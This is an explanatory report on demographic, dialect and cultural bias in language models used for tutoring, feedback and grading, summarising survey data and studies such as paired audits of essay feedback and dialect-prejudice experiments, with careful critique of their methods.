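# Demographic and cultural bias in language models used for teaching, and its effect on fairness in learning

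## Language models in teaching and what "bias" means

A large language model, or language model for short, is the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Students use them to get explanations, homework answers and comments on drafts. Teachers use them to plan lessons, make worksheets and mark work. A model's answers can change depending on what its input reveals about a student's race, gender, first language, dialect, disability, income or country, and they tend to treat one culture as the norm. Researchers, journalists and school officials call all of this "bias", but the word covers several problems that have different causes and need different tests.

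### How a language model produces an answer

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, they feed it a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and have it predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. After each round of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, usually billions of them, to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. Over many such adjustments, the model learns grammar, many facts and the habits of the people who wrote the text, including how they wrote to and about different kinds of students.

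After the first stage, the model is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions. In the second stage, developers therefore tune it on human preferences. People compare candidate answers to the same question and pick the better one, and further training shifts the model towards answers like the ones they picked. Bias can enter the model at either stage.

A prompt is everything the model receives before it answers. In a classroom tool, this often includes more than what the student typed. The company that sells the tool adds its own instructions, such as to give hints and withhold the answer. A teacher may paste in a marking guide, and the software may attach a grade level or a line from the school's records. The model uses all of this to compute its answer. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race*, contrasts this with a teacher,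 who can decide that a Spanish-sounding name has nothing to do with the quality of an essay. A language model has no separate step for discarding irrelevant details, though training can teach it to give them less weight.

A prompt can include a student's group as a stated identity, such as "the student is Hispanic", or as an implied identity, which the model can guess from a name, dialect, spelling or subject matter. Teachers probably rarely type in a student's race. But as The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, pointed out, school databases already hold information such as language status and past achievement, and a tool with access to them may receive far more than a teacher would think to mention. Students also volunteer information. In a survey for Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), 44% of American teenagers with a formal disability support plan at school had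 adjusted an AI tool to their learning needs, compared with 34% of those without. Some of these adjustments presumably involved telling the tool about a disability.

### What schools and students use the models for

This report covers language models that tutor students in conversation, comment on essays, score work, help teachers plan lessons and materials, or give study advice, such as which course to take or how to prepare for an exam.

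Students now commonly use AI for schoolwork. Seventy percent of the 1,017 teenagers whom Common Sense Media surveyed in April and May 2026 did so. Earlier surveys gave lower figures. *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (Angelo, 2026) reported 54% from a Pew Research Center survey of autumn 2025. These surveys asked different questions of different age groups, so their results can't be read as a trend. RAND, a research organisation, provides better evidence of growth because it asked about homework in both May and December 2025. Over those months, the share of students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62%, mostly because of the younger students, according to eSchool News (2026). Some higher figures count more than schoolwork. Government Technology reported that 86% of high school students had used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but that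 survey included uses such as personal conversations.

Students use the tools in different ways. Langreo and Baker (2026), in *How Teens Are Using AI*, reported on a survey of 3,000 students by Britebound, a careers nonprofit: 61% found answers to homework problems, 51% had difficult concepts explained and 46% had their writing edited. Among the AI users in the Common Sense Media survey, 40% wrote their own answer first and then asked for feedback. Neither survey had a separate entry for study advice, so the number of students who take it from a chatbot is unknown.

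Common Sense Media found that 68% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork use general-purpose chatbots, while only 14% use AI tutors such as Khanmigo. Schools have limited control over this choice. Forty-four percent of these users had run into a block on a school network or device, and more than half of that group switched to their own device. A district could vet its official tutor thoroughly and still not know how the chatbot on a student's phone responds to different dialects or names.

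Teachers mostly use AI away from the classroom. In a poll for the broadcaster NPR, Ipsos (2026) found that 62% of American school teachers had used it for their work. Of those, 69% had made study guides, quizzes or other materials with it, and 52% had planned lessons. Forty percent had created custom learning plans for students at different skill levels, the task where a teacher has most reason to describe a student to the model. *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students' critical thinking*, Ipsos' write-up of the same poll, reported weekly use at 54% for planning and administration and 23% during lessons. In *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, Brenan (2026) reported a similar total, 59%, from a Gallup survey. Growth in teachers' use seems to have stopped for now. Langreo (2026), in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, found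 educators' use steady over the past year.

Most teachers have no guidance on using AI for tutoring or grading, where bias would reach a student most directly. Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, reported a survey of 2,069 public school teachers in early 2026. Sixty-nine percent had no guidance, written or spoken, on AI for one-to-one tutoring, and 58% had none on AI for grading and feedback.

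### Five things people call bias

One form of bias is treating the same work differently depending on who submits it. For example, two students might hand in the same lab report through an app that passes their school profiles to the model. One profile mentions a learning disability, and that student gets praise and two spelling corrections. The other student gets a question about whether the temperature stayed constant during the experiment.

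Giving some students less accurate answers is a separate problem from judging their work unfairly. For example, a tutor might correctly tell a student who asks in standard English that seasons happen because the Earth's axis is tilted, but teach a student who asks in Swahili the false claim that the Earth moves closer to the Sun in summer.

Skewed scores are marks that are systematically too high or too low for one group. For example, an automated scorer might agree with trained human markers on most essays but give those by English learners (students whom a school has identified as still learning English) half a point less than the markers do. The human marks are the standard in this comparison, but they can be biased too.

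A cultural default is the set of values, examples and style that a model uses when nobody specifies a culture. For example, a teacher in Jakarta who asks for a reading passage about a family holiday might get one about Thanksgiving.

Unequal learning is a difference between groups of students in what they have learned. This difference, measured without AI help, is called the outcome gap. For example, a school might give every student an AI tutor for a term, then test them without it and find that the gap between poorer and richer students has grown.

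A tool can have any one of these kinds of bias without the others. A scorer that never receives a name or a label can't treat the same essay differently depending on who hands it in, but its scores are still skewed if it takes off marks for features of African American English (a rule-governed dialect that many Black Americans speak) in an assignment meant to test argument. A tool can also treat the same work differently without skewing the scores, as when two students with the same essay both get four out of six, but one gets advice on evidence and the other gets advice on commas. A tutor could be right equally often in every language and still base every probability question on baseball.

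Unequal learning is the kind of bias least closely tied to the others. If a teacher reads and rewrites every comment from the model before passing it on, unequal feedback may have no effect on what students learn. A model that gives everyone identical, excellent answers can still widen the outcome gap if one group uses it to check finished work and another uses it to copy.

Not every difference is a fault. Most teachers would approve of giving an English learner a glossary with a science text, even if classmates don't get one. A disparity is a measured difference between groups, with no judgement yet about whether it is unfair. A bias, in the stricter sense, is a systematic difference in a model's output that is associated with a student's group and is not justified by the student's work or needs. Showing that a disparity is a bias therefore takes an argument about fairness as well as a measurement.

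### The paired audit

The standard test for different treatment is the paired audit, in which a researcher gives a model the same student work several times and changes only the student's identity. In an invented example, a twelve-year-old writes, "School should start at nine. My brother fell asleep in math, he missed the whole test." The researcher twice asks a model to act as the teacher and write one comment to help the student revise. The first prompt ends with "The student is White," and the model returns a comment that one brother's experience won't persuade a principal, with a question about what evidence there is for other students. The second prompt ends with "The student is Hispanic," and the model returns thanks for a touching family story and an explanation that a comma can't join two sentences.

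Neither comment is wrong, and the comma does need fixing. But only the first sends the student off to look for evidence.

A single pair like this proves nothing, because a chatbot's output is normally partly random and the same prompt sent twice can return two different comments. The researcher needs many essays, and preferably several runs of each prompt, to measure how much the comments vary when nothing has changed. If the difference between labels is clearly larger than this random variation, the label caused it. Because the essays are identical, differences in writing skill can't explain the result, as they could if the researcher compared the feedback that real Hispanic and White students receive on their own essays.

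Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, ran an audit of this kind on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, using four models that newer ones have since surpassed. They added one sentence about the student to an otherwise identical prompt, then identified the words the models used more often under one label than under its counterpart. With 300 essays per label, about nine in ten of the 20 most distinctive words were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and with 600 all of them were.

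Results also depend on what each label is compared with. Tan and colleagues compared "Black" with "White" and "female" with "male", but compared the English learner and learning disability labels with a prompt that had no label. In those last two comparisons, part of any change may come simply from adding a remark about the student.

A paired audit cannot show that the change harms anyone. The Hechinger Report noted that feedback heavy on praise may raise a student's confidence or may deprive the student of the specific criticism that improves writing. Finding out which happens requires an experiment in which students receive the comments, revise, and later write something without help. A paired audit also doesn't measure how often such labels reach a model in real classrooms, and it can miss whole categories of bias. Swapping labels will not expose a scorer that penalises dialect, since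 the dialect stays in the essay whichever label is attached, and it will not reveal a cultural default that every student gets equally.

### Effect size and standard deviation

Once a study has found a difference, the obvious thing to ask is how big it is, and raw points are a poor guide. Two points mean little on a hundred-point test and a great deal on a six-point essay scale. Researchers therefore often divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), which measures the usual spread of scores around their average. If a class averages 70 with an SD of 10, and the scores form the familiar bell curve, about two-thirds of the students score between 60 and 80. The result of the division is one common kind of effect size:

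effect size = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ SD

A two-point gap on that test is an effect size of 0.2, or 0.2 SD. A student in the middle of the lower group would be at about the 42nd percentile of the higher group, instead of the 50th. At 0.5 SD, the same student would be at about the 31st. Under a rule of thumb from psychology, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, but the rule is a poor fit for education, where a programme that raises test scores by 0.2 SD is fairly successful.

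Effect size is separate from statistical significance, which concerns whether a difference is likely to be due to chance. With enough essays, even a gap too small to matter to any student will be statistically significant.

The effect size in a paired audit depends on which of two standard deviations (SDs) the researcher divides by. If a label lowers an essay's mark by 0.1 points on average, and marks across all the essays have an SD of 1 point, dividing by that SD gives an effect size of 0.1. But the size of the drop may vary much less between essays, with an SD of only 0.2 points, and dividing by that gives 0.5. Both calculations are legitimate. The first compares the drop with the ordinary differences between students' marks, and the second measures how consistently the label lowers marks.

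## How training data shapes the answer a student gets

If a model corrects an English learner's commas but questions a native speaker's evidence, that pattern built up over several stages of development, without any developer writing a rule for it. Lee, Hicke, Yu, Brooks and Kizilcec (2024) proposed a framework that follows bias through these stages. As *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) summarises it, bias can enter at any point from the collection of training data to the evaluation of the finished model, and existing inequalities compound it. Adapting a general model for schools leaves some of the earlier biases in place and can introduce new ones, whether a company trains the model on further examples, tunes it on people's preferences, adjusts its instructions or has it look up documents.

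Since 2024, researchers have quantified several of these stages. They have also looked more closely at what happens during use, when software or the student gives the model personal details.

### Whose writing the models learn from

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied who made those pages, using the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites archived between 2020 and 2023. About three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Most sites that could be tied to a country were American or British, and the individual creators worked mainly in creative and media jobs.

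Developers filter the raw archive to remove junk before training on it. Many filters score a page by how closely it resembles a trusted source such as Wikipedia, while others apply simple rules about length, repetition and symbols. Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters and found that the rules used for Gopher, an early DeepMind model, removed 26% of sampled pages from Northern Europe and 31% from Eastern Asia, a modest gap. Filters meant to keep only English pages also dropped some English writing from countries where English is not the main language, partly because they treat each page as being in a single language.

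African American English is much less well represented. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used an automatic classifier to search for it in 12 openly available training collections. In the general-purpose collections, between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents contained the dialect. In FineWeb-Edu, which contains only educational pages, the share was 0.0009%, or about nine documents in a million. Even these figures may be too high. Three native speakers checked a sample of the texts the classifier had flagged in one collection and found no features of the dialect in more than half of them. Many of those texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

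The speakers judged that 51% of the texts with features of African American English in the filtered version of that collection were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts imitating Black slang. The speakers also rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, though they hardly agreed on which ones. Filtering makes the shortage worse, because 13 of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tried were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English.

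### From frequent patterns to defaults

Suppose "color" appears three times as often as "colour" in the training text. If nothing in the prompt favours either spelling, the model will learn to give them odds of roughly three to one. The software that picks each word can then exaggerate those odds, so a common pattern can become a near-universal default without anyone choosing it. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the more probable words. At a temperature of 1, it picks words in proportion to their probabilities, so "color" comes up 75% of the time. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them, which turns three to one into nine to one, and "color" comes up 90% of the time.

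*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) traces a bias toward American English from training data to model answers. This bias is trivial compared with racial bias, but it is easy to count. Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British words and spellings. American forms were more common in all six collections of first-stage training text they examined and in all 21 collections used for later tuning, where they made up 76% of the matches. When ten models were given pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form, all ten assigned the British version a lower probability. Ten models also answered ordinary questions in "English", and an automatic test classed between 66% and 79% of each model's answers as American.

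Asking for British English in the prompt weakened the American default but did not remove it, and the effect varied widely between models. On encyclopedic questions, the American share of GPT-4o's answers fell from 79% to 45%, while the share for StableLM, a small model from a British company, fell only from 74% to 70%.

Models' defaults also affect the content of their answers. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three models to speak as an African American man or woman from a named city and tell their life story. The prompt didn't mention hardship, but the ten stories they read from each model often featured absent fathers, gangs and an escape through basketball or the army. The dialect was also inaccurate. In interviews with real speakers, "ain't" appeared in about 85 of every 10,000 sentences. Google's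 Gemma 2 used it three times as often, and GPT-4o mini almost never used it.

### A worked example with two extra words

The same arithmetic explains how a label changes feedback. A student writes, "i think zoos should close because the animals look sad." A feedback tool uses a model to write one comment, which so far reads *Where you write "i think",*. The next word could be "explain", to ask the student why, "capitalize", to correct the I, or "cut", to suggest removing the phrase and stating the claim directly. A second prompt is identical except that it describes the student as an English learner, much as one version of Tan and colleagues' prompt did. The probabilities below are invented, and a real model would spread them over many thousands of tokens.

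| Next word | No label | "English learner" in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| explain | 50% | 25% |
| capitalize | 30% | 60% |
| cut | 20% | 15% |

Adding the label makes the odds of "explain" against "capitalize" four times lower, from 5:3 to 5:12. The choice also affects the rest of the comment, which will be about a capital letter once the model has produced "capitalize".

If the tool writes five comments and each starts independently with these odds, the chance that none prompts the student to explain anything is 3% without the label and 24% with it. The gap is wider at a temperature of 0.5, where "explain" comes up 66% of the time for the unlabelled student and 14% of the time for the English learner.

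The two words presumably have this effect because text that mentions English learners talks about grammar and vocabulary more than most text does, which makes grammatical words more probable when the phrase appears. The training text may also reflect teachers' habits. Tan and colleagues cite research in which teachers expected less of English learners, and White teachers gave minority students more praise and less criticism.

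### What human raters add

The second stage of training can correct or strengthen such associations. People can't compare every pair of answers a model might produce, so developers often train a separate reward model to predict which answer the raters would prefer. The reward model stands in for the raters during training, so if it misjudges one dialect, it passes the error on to the chatbot.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers from a benchmark, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. They then used software to convert the questions and answers into African American English and repeated the test. All 17 models became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but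 favoured an answer that gave out a number when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The reward models also gave higher scores to the mainstream versions of the texts, but this result is less certain. On texts written by people, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no clear preference. Speakers had rated the output of part of the conversion software as only moderately natural, so some models may have given lower scores because the writing was awkward. The test on human-written texts was also limited, because the texts were not answers to any question. We can say with some confidence that reward models judge answers in African American English less reliably. It is hard to establish whether the raters are to blame, because developers publish little about who the raters are.

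### Open and hidden stereotypes

Human feedback can also hide a bias. The best-known evidence is *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in *Nature* the same year. The newest model it tested was GPT-4, so its results are dated, but later researchers have built on its design.

The researchers borrowed a method from linguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two accents and describe each speaker. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and matched each with a translation into standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each text in a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared the model's probabilities for adjectives such as "intelligent"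 and "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. Since the two texts meant the same thing, only the dialect could explain a difference. A second version with unmatched tweets, which was less controlled but more realistic, gave similar results.

When the same models were asked about African Americans by name, GPT-4's top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When it was given only text in African American English, its top adjectives for the speaker were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, these hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. In made-up trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 69% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62% when it was in standard English. The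 models also assigned lower IQs to the dialect's speakers, the finding most relevant to teaching.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, trained with it, to see what effect the feedback had. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the favourability of open stereotypes rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The favourability of hidden stereotypes went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change well within chance. Larger models also showed less open prejudice and more hidden prejudice. The researchers attribute this to developers knowing about open racism, so that they filter it out of the data, train against it and test for it, while nobody had been checking for prejudice against a dialect. A model could therefore pass its developer's bias tests and still have the hidden associations.

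Later work has found the hidden bias in newer models, though it often looks smaller. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. Nearly every difference favoured standard English. Most were small to moderate, with an effect size of about 0.6 to 0.7 for how articulate the tweet was and less than 0.2 for determination. These effect sizes are the average difference between paired tweets divided by the standard deviation of those differences, so they measure how consistent the gap was.

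The gaps grew when a model was given both versions of a tweet at once, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by about half on average. A teacher who pastes in several essays and asks a model to rank them creates the same kind of comparison.

Naming the dialect had mixed effects in the study by Kondapally and colleagues. When models rated tweets one at a time, it slightly reduced the bias in two of the three models, and the clear increases came in side-by-side comparisons. Kondapally and colleagues report that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, and they present this as contradicting the earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues. But Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing any dialect text, whereas the later study added a dialect label to a tweet already written in the dialect. A model may have learned to describe a group favorably and still rate text in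 its dialect lower.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the test to Nigeria with ten openly available models, asking them about people as tenants, neighbours and roommates. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both drew more negative adjectives than standard American English, while Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices, drew fewer. This suggests that the models do not penalise a variety simply for being Nigerian.

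However, the effect sizes were small, at 0.18 for African American English and 0.12 for Pidgin. They were only modestly larger than those the researchers found when they replaced the dialect text with something meaningless, such as whether the person liked red or blue. Pidgin also made opposite descriptions more likely, such as both "loud" and "quiet" for a roommate, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them. Neither of these newer studies covers the models now behind the main chatbots.

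### How a student's identity reaches the model

Any of this can affect a student only if the conversation contains some clue to who the student is. The most direct source is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company or school places before every conversation. These might mention that the tool serves a bilingual programme or a class for students with learning disabilities. Another source is a stored profile, such as a line from the school's records. Tan and colleagues note that companies now have access to databases linking academic records with race, gender and family income.

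Chat memory is less visible. Some chatbots save notes from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones. If a student mentions in September that her family speaks Vietnamese at home, the chatbot may add that fact to the prompt when she asks for help with an essay in March, even if she has forgotten mentioning it.

During training, models also learn to track clues about the author in the writing itself, because those clues help predict the next word. A text with "colour" in its first line is more likely to mention a lorry than a truck, and a writer who leaves out "is" once will probably do so again. A student's essay contains many such clues, including missing articles, idioms carried over from another language, and a subject such as a quinceañera or a cricket club. Earlier research cited by Tan and colleagues found that models can infer students' identities from their essays, and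 an automatic scorer might pick up a student's first language in this way.

A model can stereotype a writer without first assigning them to a group. Hofmann and colleagues found that a single dialect feature, such as "ain't" or "be" for a habitual action, was enough to trigger the stereotypes, and that texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

Stated and implied identity can have different effects. When Tan and colleagues replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, some of the same shifts in feedback appeared but were smaller and less consistent. In Haq and Saldías (2026), *Dialect vs Demographics*, two open models refused more requests when a user said he was Black, but almost none when the request itself was in African American English. Results from tests that use only labels may therefore not hold when the labels are absent.

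### Reading a model's picture of its user

Researchers can also look for these guesses inside the model. A model turns each token in a prompt into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) searched three small open models for the part of this representation that tracks how expert the user seems.

They wrote one set of sentences that an expert might say, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another for beginners. They averaged the model's numbers for each set and subtracted:

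expertise direction = average for expert sentences − average for beginner sentences

To score a new prompt, they measured how far its representation pointed along that direction. They also checked that the direction affected the model's answers, using a technique called steering. Adding the direction to the model's representations while it wrote an answer raised the answer's reading level, and subtracting it lowered the level.

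The team then added short descriptions of the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman," to 2,000 questions about work. In all three models, users described as adults scored as more expert than those described as children, as they should. Stated income shifted both the score and the reading level of the answers, although a person's income doesn't show whether they understand a question.

For race and gender, Fuentes and Mueller report shifts in the internal score with little change in the answers, and conclude that testing output alone can miss a bias. But according to the caption of their main chart, the differences by race and gender were not significant. The direction was also inconsistent, since the larger Gemma model gave Black, Hispanic and low-income users high expertise scores. The experiment does show one way a model's impression of a user can set the difficulty of an explanation,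 but the users were adults who stated their group outright, so it doesn't show that a model forms the same impression from a child's prose.

### Which steps are demonstrated

The last step, in which a clue in the prompt changes the answer, has the strongest support. Paired audits and matched-text tests show it directly, and steering experiments give similar evidence for one link inside the model.

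The link between training text and a particular chatbot's behaviour is inferred. Proving it would mean changing the text, retraining the model and comparing the two versions. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model, and usually cannot even read its training text. Deas and colleagues could examine only open collections, some built to imitate commercial ones, because the data behind models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 is unavailable. Hofmann and colleagues point to online parodies of Black speech as one likely source of the hidden stereotypes, but they did not trace any association back to a parody.

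Small models offer a partial way around this. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) uses one to trace, under controlled conditions, how social themes pass from the training text into the model's internal representations. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) examines models trained on a child-oriented collection of text that is small enough for researchers to alter and train on again. The collection has a higher rate of toxic and hateful sentences than the much larger one used to train BERT, an early Google model, and a similar mix of topics. The study concludes that the small models can acquire bias in much the same way as BERT. This makes it more credible that models pick up bias from their training text, but it can't show which text led a commercial tutor to treat a student as less capable.

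The role of human feedback is similarly uncertain, because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than that one step. Nayeem and Rafiei made a closer comparison, using versions of five model families from before and after the second stage of training. The preference for American English was stronger after that stage in all five. But they say that only a controlled experiment could isolate the cause, and only the developers could run one on commercial models.

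## Different feedback on the same essay

A teacher could make dozens of reasonable comments on the same draft, and a model can choose freely among them. *Marked Pedagogies*, the paired audit by Tan and colleagues, is the fullest test of how a label changes that choice. The title borrows a term from linguistics, where a group is "marked" if people name it because it departs from an assumed norm. A marked pedagogy is the style of teaching a model adopts when a prompt names such a group.

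### The essays and the prompts

The 600 essays came from PERSUADE, a public collection of American students' writing. Half were letters to a principal about whether to make community service compulsory. The other half argued that a face-shaped hill on Mars is a natural landform. The researchers used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They told each model to act as a middle school English teacher, pick out excerpts from the essay and write a comment on each.

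Each model received each essay 13 times, once with no description of the student and 12 times with a different one-sentence description. Eight of the descriptions used the labels under study (low achievement, English learner, learning disability, Black, Hispanic, Asian, female and unmotivated). The other four (high achievement, White, male and motivated) served as comparisons. This produced 2,400 sets of comments for each version of the prompt, or about 31,000 in all.

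The basic prompt was a request for feedback that would "best address the student's needs". When the next sentence identified the student as an English learner, the prompt was close to a request for comments on English. A request for feedback only on the argument might have produced smaller shifts. The wording doesn't excuse shifts based on race or gender, because a teacher can't infer what a writer needs from either.

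### Comparing two piles of comments

To find the words typical of each label, Tan and colleagues compared word frequencies in two piles of comments. The basic quantity is the log-odds ratio:

log-odds ratio = ln(odds of the word in pile A ÷ odds of the word in pile B)

Suppose "evidence" appears 300 times per 100,000 words under one label and 600 times under another. The odds ratio is about one half, and its natural logarithm is about −0.7. A word that appears three times under the first label and six times under the second has the same log-odds ratio, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers therefore divided each log-odds ratio by an estimate of how much it would vary by chance. The result, called a z-score, is about −10 for "evidence" in this example and −1 for the rarer word. They kept words that had at least 30 uses and a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96,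 the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their version of the method also pulls the estimates for rare words towards zero.

They then removed filler words and words from the essay topics, such as "alien", and kept only words that stood out in more than one model. After merging near-synonyms, they took the 20 words with the highest z-scores for each label and read the comments containing them. They interpreted the words by discussing them, so there is no measure of whether independent readers would have agreed.

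### What changed with each label

With the English learner label, the models used words such as "spelling", "verb" and "tense" more often, and "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument" less often. One GPT-4o comment began, "Remember to capitalize 'I' when you use it to refer to yourself." With no label, a typical GPT-4o comment asked for more specific examples or evidence.

With the learning disability label, the feedback used the words "shorter", "simpler", "easier" and "let's". One GPT-4o comment began with "Great start to your argument!", followed by a request to split a sentence. Without the label, a GPT-3.5 comment described "item" as vague, offered "policy" or "initiative" instead, and included a question about how community service makes people feel safer.

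Low achievers got blunt corrections, such as "Please fix the spelling error in 'loooked'." High achievers got more praise and more ambitious suggestions. Llama 3.3 called one argument "compelling" and suggested that the student address counterarguments.

For students labelled Black, the models used words such as "powerful", "systemic" and "historical" more often. GPT-4o wrote, "Your personal story is powerful!" GPT-3.5 suggested that community service could "empower you and your peers as young Black leaders". Words about argument, such as "evidence" and "claim", became less common, but so did "spelling", "grammar" and "correct". The drop in these language words fits poorly with one of the paper's conclusions, that the models treated Black students, like English learners and Hispanic and Asian students, as having limited English. In the word list for Black students, only "polished" clearly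 supports that conclusion.

The conclusion is much better supported for Hispanic students, whose list includes "English", "vocabulary" and "verb", although the prompt gave no indication that these students were still learning English. The list also includes "family" and "cultural", and GPT-4o suggested that one student add the sentence "we might have other important things to do, like family responsibilities". The list for Asian students is similar but has more words about respect and education. GPT-4o told one student to capitalise the word "I" "to show self-respect".

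The models more often advised students labelled White to avoid the first person and stick to facts. So they encouraged some students to bring their own background into an argumentative essay and discouraged others, although the essays and assignments were the same.

Girls received more affectionate feedback, such as Llama 3.1's comment, "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" A comment to a boy read, "Try providing additional evidence or examples from the article to support this claim."

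The unmotivated label also made the models' comments warmer, but some of the warmer comments still gave substantive advice. GPT-4o opened one with "Interesting start!" and then asked the student to back up the point with evidence from the article, which is nearly the advice the boy got. "Why", "how" and "explain" were typical of comments to unmotivated students, while "grammatical", "correct" and "formal" were typical of comments to motivated ones. Sparks reported that unmotivated writers got more edits to spelling and grammar, but the word lists suggest that motivated writers did.

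### How large the changes were

To measure each shift, Tan and colleagues calculated the share of words in a set of comments that came from a label's list of 20, again leaving out filler and topic words. They then estimated how much each description changed that share, controlling for the essay's score and the student's real characteristics. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to feedback with no description.

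| Label | Share of its typical words with no description | Change with the label | Change with the comparison label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low achievement | 10.61% | +2.37 | −4.25 (high achievement) |
| English learner | 4.91% | +3.83 | not tested |
| Learning disability | 3.26% | +3.33 | not tested |
| Black | 1.04% | +1.87 | +0.35 (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.71% | +2.01 | +0.31 (White) |
| Asian | 2.45% | +1.44 | +0.32 (White) |
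| Female | 6.08% | +0.58 | −0.35 (male) |
| Unmotivated | 5.80% | +4.26 | +0.96 (motivated) |

In a hundred counted words of feedback, a student with no description would see about one word from the Black list, and a student labelled Black would see about three. For the English learner list, the number rises from about five to nearly nine. The female label had the weakest effect, roughly half a word per hundred.

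Labels often changed the wording of the feedback about ten times as much as the student's real characteristics or the essay's quality did. This result covers only the words on these lists.

As the row for low achievement shows, calling a student a low achiever changed the feedback less than calling the student a high achiever, so the default feedback, given when the models knew nothing about the student, was closer to what weak students received. Tan told The Hechinger Report that this default feedback was rather discouraging and focused on corrections. The study needs it as a point of comparison, but that description makes it a poor standard of good teaching.

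These numbers are partly circular, because the researchers counted the words in the same feedback they had used to choose them. If someone sent one prompt twice, with no label either time, and picked the 20 words that happened to be more common in the first batch of feedback, counting those words would show a rise in that batch even though nothing had changed. The problem is worst for the English learner and learning disability labels, where the researchers used the same comparison to choose the words and to measure the rise. For the other labels, they chose the words against a comparison label such as White but measured the rise against feedback with no description, so the two steps shared only the labelled comments.

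Choosing the words and counting them in the same essays probably inflated the difference only slightly. The groups were large, and a word had to stand out in more than one model to make the list, so chance is unlikely to explain a rise from five words in a hundred to nearly nine. The exact sizes still deserve some caution. A cleaner design would choose the words using half of the essays and count them in the other half.

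The rises are also hard to compare, because a list full of everyday words such as "you", "can" and "try" can gain four points more easily than a list with words like "systemic". So the table doesn't show that calling a student unmotivated matters more than calling the student Black.

The racial and gender lists may also depend on the topic. When the researchers built separate lists for the two assignments, 63–72% of the top words matched for labels about learning needs and motivation, but only 24–38% matched for race and gender. These figures understate the agreement because near-synonyms counted as mismatches. However, the Black, Hispanic, Asian and female lists all include "responsibility", a word that feedback on a letter about compulsory community service would be likely to use anyway. It is not known how the lists would differ for other kinds of writing, such as a lab report.

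### Praise bias and withheld criticism

Tan and colleagues interpret many of the shifts as two biases that psychologists first described in human teachers. Positive feedback bias means giving students from some groups more praise for the same work, and feedback withholding bias means giving them less of the criticism that would help them improve. Tan and colleagues report both biases for students labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled.

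Word frequencies are weak evidence that some groups of students get more praise, because some of the differences are one kind of praise replacing another. Feedback to Black students used "great" and "excellent" more often than feedback to White students, but "good" less often. Feedback to girls used "love" and "wonderful" more often, and "good" and "interesting" less often.

Withheld criticism is even harder to detect from word frequencies, because they are relative. If a model writes ten words of criticism to one student, and the same ten words plus ten words of praise to another, criticism makes up all of the first student's feedback but only half of the second's, even though both received the same criticism. Showing that a model withholds criticism would require counting the critical comments on each essay, and ideally having teachers judge how useful they were. Tan and colleagues didn't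 do this. The comments they quote do suggest that some students got less help with their arguments, but they chose those comments to illustrate the word lists.

In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) compared feedback from an instructor and three models on 3,041 answers to computer science questions at a Spanish university, but did not compare groups of students. They used typical phrases to classify each piece of feedback by whether it praised the student, pointed out missing content, identified a misunderstanding or suggested an improvement. On the weakest answers, which the instructor had scored 0 to 2 out of 10, the instructor's feedback included praise 23% of the time and the models' 47–57%. The instructor pointed out a misunderstanding in 31% of these cases, and the models in 5–7%.

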